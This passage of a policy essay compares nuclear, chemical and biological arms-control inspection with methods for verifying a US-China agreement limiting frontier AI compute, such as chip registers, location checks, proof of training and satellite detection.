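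The Cold War offers some evidence that one agreement can lead to another. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement, and the first limits on long-range missiles came one day after the Incidents at Sea agreement. But fear of nuclear war and a general thaw probably produced all of these agreements, so the sequence doesn't prove that one led to another. The Soviet stockpile still grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. The first treaty that let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's missile bases came 24 years after the hotline agreement, and if AI diplomacy moved at the same pace from 2026, inspections would begin in 2050.

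The other reading is that channels make rivalry safer but don't otherwise change it. Bessent said almost the same to CNBC: the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and American laboratories had to keep their lead. His government tightened its chip controls that same week. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support. Kyle Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

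A channel might even encourage racing. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, if a country gains 2 by accelerating alone and haste does 2.5 of harm to each side, both can hold back. A channel that reduced the harm to 1.5 by stopping accidents from turning into crises would give each a reason to speed up. But if the two countries are in a trust dilemma, where each would hold back if it expected the other to, regular contact between officials could build some of the trust they lack.

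The events of 2026 fit the second reading better. Both governments have put the dialogue and the channel in writing, but these don't oblige any developer to stop anything. Trump's promise of guardrails is the main evidence for the first reading, but he gave no details and had been reluctant to add guardrails in September, so it deserves only a little weight. A published threshold or joint tests of a real frontier model would be stronger evidence. The channel would be worth having even if it never led to a limit, because an accident that one side takes for an attack could start a war.

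### The states left outside

The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, complains that the two powers have built "a private room". A channel between Washington and Beijing does nothing for the other 191 members of the UN, and it may harm them if the two powers define an "incident" or a dangerous capability to suit themselves and then present the definition to everyone else. The Tribune wants India to help shape these terms before they are settled. Australia has the simplest grievance, since an American company's agent intruded on its systems and the new channel would have carried the warning to China rather than Australia.

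China says the dialogue does not replace wider talks. Asked in September whether it would be a sufficient framework for the world, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the UN should remain the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing gives up nothing by saying this as long as Washington rejects any UN role, but there are good precedents for two countries agreeing first and others following. In November 2014 the United States and China jointly announced their climate targets, which helped make the Paris Agreement possible a year later. Several Western countries copied the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement in their own deals with Moscow in the 1980s.

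The largest example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, other countries negotiated changes, and nearly every state has since joined. The treaty also illustrates the Tribune's complaint, because it let the countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, while the others that joined had to promise never to acquire any. A treaty on frontier AI that began in the same way would probably protect the American and Chinese lead. Other states might accept that in return for access to the technology and real limits on the two leaders, but a telephone line would give them little reason to accept it.

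Washington and Beijing could answer part of the objection now by promising to warn any country that an incident affects. They could do this without sharing secrets with each other, and such a promise would have helped Australia somewhat.

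## How nuclear inspection works and what made it possible

The 2026 agreements between the United States and China give neither government a way to check what the other reports. The IAEA has checked governments' reports on their nuclear material since the early 1960s. Its inspectors are very good at confirming that declared material is still where it should be, but much worse at finding what a government has hidden. They can do very little once a government stops letting them in.

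In 2025 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent more than 14,000 days in the field and worked at over 1,400 facilities, and the agency drew conclusions about 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported that the nuclear material under safeguards comes to about 250,000 "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb.

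### Declaring and counting

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The government then declares its nuclear facilities, hands over their designs, and reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location that uses nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

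Inspectors compare a plant's designs with the actual buildings, because a pipe missing from the drawings could carry material past the measuring instruments. Under the original rule, a government normally had to send the designs at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new plant. The current rule requires the first design information as soon as the government decides to build.

The next step is material accountancy. The operator measures everything that enters and leaves the plant and regularly takes stock of what is inside. Inspectors check the records against their own measurements and calculate the material unaccounted for:

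material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 338 kg, 12 kg is missing. That is more than one "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The 8 kg figure is a working convention rather than a safe limit. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and some physicists think a skilled designer could manage with much less.

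But the missing 12 kg may never have existed. A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and nobody can measure exactly how much was in the fuel or how much is stuck in the pipes. A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to handle about that much, and the IAEA expects reprocessing plants to have an error of about 1 per cent.

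If the 80 kg is the standard deviation of an error that follows a bell curve, inspectors who accept a false alarm one year in twenty must ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg. Stealing 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to only about 6 per cent. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the theft, the thief would have to take about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs.

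Counting more often helps detect a sudden theft. With monthly stocktaking, the plant handles about 667 kg between counts, and the error falls to just under 7 kg. Taking 8 kg at once would then set off an alarm about a third of the time, though inspectors would also face a false alarm about every 20 months. A thief who took two-thirds of a kilogram each month would still be hard to catch, especially if a badly calibrated instrument always erred in the same direction.

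Large gaps occur in practice. In 2003 Japan announced that it could not account for 206 kg of plutonium after 25 years of work at Tokai, a smaller reprocessing plant. Officials then recalculated how much had entered the plant, decayed or gone into waste, and reduced the gap to 59 kg. No evidence of theft emerged, but accountancy alone could not have ruled it out.

### What the other measures add

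A thief could take 8 kg of nuclear material from a large plant without the loss showing in its accounts, but would still have to carry it out of the building. Inspectors therefore put seals on containers and doors, and aim cameras and radiation detectors at the routes material could leave by. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, but inspectors then know which container to measure again. As long as the seals and recordings are intact, the agency has what it calls continuity of knowledge and can rely on its earlier measurements.

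In routine inspections, inspectors check a sample of the stock. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief could take 8 kg by emptying four of them. If inspectors measure 50 containers at random, they have about a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one empty one. For a 90 per cent chance, they would need to measure about 87. The thief could instead take 0.4 kg from each of 20 containers. A random sample of 50 would almost certainly include one of those, but inspectors would need a more precise measurement to notice the loss. They therefore check many items roughly and a few very carefully.

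Inspections must be timely as well as precise. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state that had prepared in advance could turn the metal into weapon parts in a week or two. Low-enriched uranium needs much more work before it can be used in a weapon, so a yearly check is enough.

Inspectors use environmental sampling to detect undeclared nuclear activity. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse the particles collected, which can be far too small to see. The mix of isotopes in a particle shows how highly the uranium was enriched. In January 2023, inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7 per cent at Iran's Fordow plant, where Iran had declared enrichment up to 60 per cent. Iran blamed a brief fluctuation in the process, and the agency later said it had no further questions. A particle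 is therefore strong evidence that uranium was enriched to a particular level, but it doesn't show whether this was deliberate.

If the agency still cannot get an adequate explanation, it can request a special inspection, which can cover places that routine visits do not. It has rarely done so. Romania invited one in 1992, after its revolution, to examine what the previous government had done. In 1993 the agency demanded one from North Korea, which refused.

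Inspectors supply the evidence, and two political bodies decide how to respond. The director general reports the inspectors' findings to the Board of Governors, where 35 member states vote on whether a country has broken its agreement. Under Article XII.C of the agency's statute, a board that finds non-compliance "shall" report it to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. But the board has considerable freedom to decide whether a violation is serious enough to report and when to report it, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). A binding decision by the Security Council then requires nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

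### Iraq and the undeclared buildings

Iraq joined the NPT when it took effect in 1970. Inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi engineers were working on enriching uranium with large electromagnets, some of them in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors did not go into those buildings because routine inspection covered only declared material.

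After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors access to any site they chose, and they uncovered most of the nuclear weapons programme within months. They also learned that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had begun a crash effort to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel. The plan depended on finishing the work between two inspections. Accountancy would have revealed the theft eventually, but possibly too late to stop Iraq from making a bomb.

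The main response was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the board approved in 1997. A government that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also take environmental samples at other locations. A secret bomb programme needs many things besides uranium, and the protocol gives inspectors more chances to notice one of them.

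More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but joining is voluntary. Where a state hasn't joined, the agency can say that declared material is still in peaceful use, but it has a much weaker basis for saying that there is no undeclared material. Even under the protocol, inspectors need a reason to look in a particular place, which often comes from satellite images or a member state's spies.

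### North Korea and the right to leave

North Korea's case began as a success for inspection. In 1992 its government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. Plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium, which reprocessing removes, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was last separated. The agency's samples pointed to several occasions, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that might hold the waste.

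The agency asked to inspect both places in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. Article X of the treaty allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors in return for fuel oil and two new reactors of a less dangerous type. That deal collapsed in 2002 over a suspected second programme, based on uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its final withdrawal in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

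Inspectors caught North Korea making a false declaration involving a very small quantity, but the country still got the bomb. It had used its years as a member to acquire technology, then left when inspection became inconvenient. Inspectors later returned for a while, but North Korea has admitted none since April 2009. The IAEA now relies mainly on satellite images, which can show when a building went up but not how many centrifuges are inside. In November 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that North Korea had been enlarging its enrichment plant at Yongbyon since mid-September and had finished the outside of the extension by late October, according to An Ninh Thủ Đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*.

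### Iran, where the count stopped

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. According to the United Nations' summary of a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and monitoring of it in return for relief from sanctions. The agency repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States left the deal anyway in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors lost access to the workshops where it made centrifuges.

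Inspectors could still count Iran's uranium. When Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which is the basis for the figure of ten possible weapons in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

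The day before the attack, the board had found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain uranium traces at sites it had never declared. That case therefore began with environmental sampling and mostly concerned old activities, while the later dispute is about access to a large stock that Iran had declared.

The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July, agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections could resume, and cancelled that agreement in November. American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026. Inspectors have since worked only at the Bushehr power plant.

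Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the agency's board in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). That is plausible for a collapsed tunnel, but by the IAEA's count the June 2025 attacks missed 13 of the 22 declared facilities, and Iran has kept inspectors out of most of those too. It has also failed to send a written account of what remains, which wouldn't require anyone to enter a damaged site.

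Iran's better argument is that a declaration can serve as a list of targets. In February 2026 it told the agency that normal safeguards would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". A state that expects another attack has a reason to hide the location of its uranium, even if it has no plan to build a bomb. Safeguards work much better when governments trust that nobody will use what they declare to attack them. The agency maintains, correctly, that Iran's legal duties still apply, but that doesn't remove the incentive to hide the uranium.

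The agency now knows so little about Iran's programme that it can't say exactly where one declared enrichment plant is. Iran declared the plant, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, shortly before the first attacks, and inspectors arranged a visit but never got there. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, but not what the vehicles were carrying. Grossi told the Security Council in October that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran rebuilding its damaged facilities, but that nothing could replace access, Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reported.

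The IAEA's board adopted another resolution on 10 June 2026 telling Iran to account for its nuclear material and admit inspectors. It had already put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times, according to ABP Live. The board voted to report Iran on 9 September, about 15 months after finding it non-compliant. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. When the Council met in October, Russia and China opposed putting the matter on the agenda. They couldn't veto a procedural vote and lost it 11 to 2, but either could block new sanctions.

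In its report of 13 November, the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency suggested that Iran readmit inspectors gradually. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied in effect that the agency could not demand access to sites under threat or attack until it condemned the attacks, Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported.

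None of this proves that Iran has moved uranium into a weapons programme. But the agency's standard is to detect such a loss within about a month, and it has had no access to this stock for almost 18 months.

### Why states let inspectors in

Most governments accepted inspection in return for reactors, fuel or training. President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 that countries with nuclear technology should share it for peaceful purposes under international supervision. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was meant both to promote nuclear energy and to check how it was used. The NPT extended this trade to all its members by recognising their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promising cooperation.

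Nuclear exporters helped enforce the bargain. Since 1992 the main suppliers have generally sold reactors and fuel only to states with safeguards on all their nuclear material, although they made an exception for India in 2008. Refusing inspection therefore made reactors and fuel harder to get, at least for a country that could not build everything itself.

The superpowers had their own reasons to support the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Soviet Union particularly disliked the idea of a West German bomb, while the United States worried that allies with their own weapons might drag it into a war. They could cooperate because the treaty mainly constrained other countries. Neither had to give up any warheads or admit inspectors to its weapons plants. The American promise to defend West Germany and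 Japan also made it easier for those countries to forgo nuclear weapons.

The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their arsenals, and in return they promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. They don't have to accept the agency's inspections, though all five have offered some civilian facilities for inspection. India refused to join partly because it considered the arrangement discriminatory. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and all three now have nuclear weapons.

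Even countries that did not want the bomb worried about inspectors. West German and Japanese companies feared that inspectors would learn their commercial secrets and that inspections would put them at a disadvantage against American and British competitors. The United States and Britain responded by offering to put their civilian plants under safeguards. The standard agreement negotiated in 1971 also protected commercial secrets and limited routine inspectors to agreed "strategic points" within a plant. These limits helped bring major industrial states into the system, but they also made it easier for Iraq to hide its enrichment work near buildings that inspectors knew well.

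### Chemical weapons, biological weapons

The NPT sets different rules for members with and without nuclear weapons, while the treaties on chemical and biological weapons ban those weapons for every member, though these two treaties differ sharply from each other on inspection.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | IAEA | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | None |
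| What inspectors can count | Plutonium and uranium | Declared weapons and certain industrial chemicals | No inspectors |
| Remedy for a suspicion | Special inspection | Challenge inspection | Complaint to the Security Council |
| Members that may keep the weapons | Five | None | None |

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Its inspectors watched governments destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, a task the United States completed in July 2023. They also visit commercial plants that make chemicals with possible military uses. Chemical companies had helped design and test the inspection rules, partly to protect their reputation and trade secrets.

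On paper, the convention goes further than nuclear safeguards. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's executive council can stop the inspection. No member has ever used this power, perhaps because an accuser would look foolish if inspectors found nothing and might face a similar demand in return.

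Like the IAEA, chemical weapons inspectors can confirm what a state declares much more easily than they can find what it leaves out. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after joining.

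The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had continued after the ban. Governments negotiated an inspection protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose defensive research and company secrets.

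The difference has a technical cause. A militarily useful chemical arsenal weighs tonnes, but a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a single vial, often in the same equipment that makes vaccines. There is no biological equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) think AI still lacks such measurements.

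Visits can be useful even where inspectors have little to count. In January 1991, American and British experts toured four Soviet biological institutes under a special arrangement. Their hosts denied making weapons, but the visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived, because they had seen production equipment far larger than civilian research seemed to need and a chamber that appeared suitable for testing explosives.

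## What inspecting an AI agreement would require

Inspectors would need something to count under an agreement to limit AI, and in most detailed proposals they would count computer chips. They could already check the chips in a large data centre that a government has declared, but they would struggle to find a small hidden one. Small data centres matter more every year because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute.

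### From a limit to a number of chips

Inspectors would have to check that no party trains or runs AI systems beyond an agreed limit. Ideally the limit would depend on how dangerous a system is. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest that an international body might approve each system based on a safety case, a developer's structured argument that the system is safe. They find this hard to work out while the field understands AI safety so poorly, so their stand-in for danger is the compute used in pre-training, usually the largest stage of training.

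Compute is easier to inspect than data or algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons: large training runs need buildings and a lot of power, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and the amount of computing can be measured against a limit. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium for similar reasons. Every nuclear weapon requires at least one of these materials, though neither is itself a weapon.

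Suppose the limit for one training run is 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of measurement, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

That is about 29,000 chips working for 100 days and drawing some 29 megawatts (MW), which is hard to miss.

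The difficulty of the inspectors' task depends heavily on where the limit is set. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which cap training runs, at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 289,000 chips for 100 days, while a run of 10²⁴ takes only 289. A treaty with the highest of these limits would therefore be far easier to verify than one with the lowest, even if the two were otherwise identical.

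### What each method can detect

Inspectors would have to monitor declared data centres, make sure that new chips go only to those centres, and find any older chips that a government did not declare. No single method does all of this. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access to the inspected state, those that need its permission, and those that need rules about the hardware itself.

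Ansari (2026) grades the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the readiness of methods for checking that exported chips stay with their authorised users, and think a government could introduce all of these methods in about a year.

| Method | What it can detect | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
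|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips missing from the declared stock | Fairly low: owners report what they hold | Near-term (Ansari) |
| Location checks | Chips that have left their authorised area | Low | Near-term (Ansari); about a year (Avellar and Grunewald) |
| On-site inspection | Missing or extra chips at a known site | High | Ready (both papers) |
| Workload records | Undeclared or oversized training at a known site | High, unless the records protect secrets | Billing data ready; metering on the chip and proof of training need research (Ansari) |
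| Satellite and power data | Large undeclared sites | Low for satellites; power records need local cooperation | Ready for coarse detection (Ansari) |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size, if someone reports them | Varies with the protection and access a state must grant | Legal models exist; neither paper rates them |

A chip register identifies every advanced chip and tracks it from the factory to the scrapyard. Like a nuclear plant's material accounts, it is only as accurate as its initial inventory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known owner. They expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave around a million unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, a million chips could complete 34 runs of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Inspectors could also know who owns a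 chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge, and the chip returns a signed answer. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow answer is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because networks are often slow. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could run these checks for under $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and not invasive, but it gives inspectors little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

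On-site inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the register. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines work too, since a label doesn't prove what is inside. Visits take a lot of staff time, so Avellar and Grunewald would keep them for high-risk cases and use video inspections, which are cheaper but less reliable, for others. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips.

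None of this shows what the chips are doing. Cloud companies already record, for billing, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training from such data with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against operators who want to mislead it.

A treaty would need stronger evidence, such as proof of training. The developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model and a record of the data it used. Inspectors choose some stretches of the run at random, repeat them on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether the results match. If 5 per cent of the stretches were false, repeating 60 out of 1,000 would expose the fraud about 96 per cent of the time. But repeating 6 per cent of a 10²⁶-operation run would occupy about 1,700 chips for 100 days, and Ansari notes that current versions of the method are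 not provably secure. Chips could also have a built-in meter that counts their operations. Nobody has a working prototype, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years before enough chips have the meter.

Other teams are working with equipment outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This matters because the United States and China are each unlikely to trust a processor that the other supplied. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network recording with repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing monitors on racks of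 H100s, while a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the results, including the failures. A rack usually holds a few dozen of these chips, roughly a thousandth of the number in the example.

Satellites can find undeclared sites without anyone's permission. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program found every data centre above 10 MW (about 10,000 H100s) in its sample of satellite images and missed all four below that size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's. Electricity records also become less useful as sites shrink, and even a steady load of 10 MW could come from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would produce false alarms.

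These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state tries to conceal a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors cannot rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than public research suggests.

People can reveal activity that satellites miss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes secure channels, rewards, and asylum for informants and their families. One model for the rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as chemical weapons inspectors may interview a plant's staff. But a small project has few potential informants, and they take a much greater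 risk in a country without independent courts. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection alongside software and hardware methods, and warns that developers' own reports do not replace outside checks.

Combining several weak detection methods can make exposure likely. Four methods that each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a hidden site would have an 87 per cent chance together, if they failed independently. In the earlier race example, that would be enough to deter cheating for a prize of 10 but not for a prize of 100. In practice, methods that rely on the same clue, such as power use, tend to fail together.

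### Where the ratings disagree

Researchers disagree most about declared data centres, even though these should be easy to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten think existing methods are technically sufficient. Inspectors could stay on site, watch through tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and switch off any machine they could not account for. Ansari thinks the methods a treaty needs most, including proof of training and meters on chips, are the least mature, and expects them to take six to eight years or more. Harack and colleagues (2025) are closer to Koopmanschap and Barten. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they think states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

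Much of the gap comes from what each paper leaves out. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and they can always fall back on shutting a site down. Ansari looks for hardware that supplies evidence while the owner keeps working in private. A frightened government might accept permanent inspectors and outside control of the power switch during an emergency pause. Few companies would want to operate that way for years, so Ansari's estimate is the better guide to a lasting treaty.

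The papers also disagree about identity checks on people who buy or rent chips. Avellar and Grunewald call these checks established, referring to exporters, who already screen their own buyers. Ansari calls them near-term, but is thinking of cloud companies that would have to share customer information with each other.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to share their views on these methods. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper published on 24 November, concludes that some methods are more mature than others and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing. American companies also want this work done. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

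### Why a fixed limit wears out

Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year. After one year, matching a system that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take a third as many, or about 9,600 chips running for 100 days. After two years, it would take about 3,200 chips for the same time. If the treaty's limit were still 10²⁶ by then, it would allow a system that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ operations when governments signed.

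Nobody knows the real rate precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models directly, also finds a very wide range. The table shows how many H100s could match the original result in 100 days.

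| Years after signing | Efficiency doubles yearly | Triples yearly | Rises sixfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 14,500 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 7,200 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 3 | 3,600 | 1,100 | 130 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 360 | 22 |

Satellite detection becomes unreliable below about 10,000 chips. The example falls below that number after 18 months at the slowest of these rates, just under a year at the middle one, and seven months at the fastest. Nvidia already sells chips at least twice as fast as the H100, and using them would cut every number in the table by at least half.

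Governments could keep lowering the limit. At the middle rate, it would have to fall to about 10²⁵ operations after two years and 4 × 10²³ after five, when 120 chips could reach it in 100 days. But commercial growth creates pressure to raise it. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a fixed limit affects more and more ordinary products. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that figure to 10²⁶. Raising it makes sense for a rule meant to single out the leading developers, but a treaty meant to prevent a particular danger would need to lower its limit over time.

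Some evidence suggests that low limits would lose their effect more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient in ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. In very small training runs, of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the same period could be only twentyfold, or about 1.35 times a year. But those runs are ten billion times smaller than the limit in the example, so they are weak evidence about how it would fare. The study also attributes most of the measured progress to two changes in how developers design and train models. If future gains come in similar jumps, a limit that fell by the same fraction every year would be too strict in some years and too loose in others.

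AI could also speed up the research that makes training more efficient. Tadepalli models what happens when the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed while AI takes over more of the research. These conditions resemble those under a treaty that freezes the stock of chips but doesn't restrict research. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. However, the model leaves out a shortage of chips for experiments, which could slow progress and which a treaty might create.

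Scher therefore wants restrictions on research as well as chips, and lists 28 ways to verify or support them, from auditors inside companies to automated reviews of code. Small experiments would be almost impossible to find. A study that Scher cites found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Larger tests are easier to detect, and researchers need them because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed to a tenth of its earlier pace, efficiency would take ten years to triple instead of one, so even a ban that some researchers evaded could keep a limit on chips effective for much longer. The figure is speculative, as Scher says. Many democracies would also find it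 very hard to accept criminal penalties for doing research.

### Chips compared with nuclear material

Advanced chips, like bomb material, are scarce and expensive, but they don't emit radiation that detectors can pick up at a border, as plutonium does. A more serious difference is that the amount of plutonium in a bomb has barely changed in decades, so the IAEA can keep using 8 kg as its significant quantity. An AI inspectorate might have to cut its equivalent threshold by two-thirds every year.

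AI chips are easier to track at the source than uranium, which is mined on several continents. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip, and that governments could halt production if that failed. But most of these suppliers are in the United States or countries friendly to it, and China is building its own industry. China would be unlikely to accept a chip register that its rivals controlled, and the United States would want inspectors in Chinese factories too.

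Civilian use complicates inspection more for AI chips than for uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, while weapons generally use about 90 per cent, so inspectors can measure how close a stock is to weapons use. AI chips have no comparable property to measure. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The nuclear treaty could leave the superpowers' weapons plants uninspected, but an agreement on frontier AI would achieve little unless inspectors could enter the most important sites in the United States and China.

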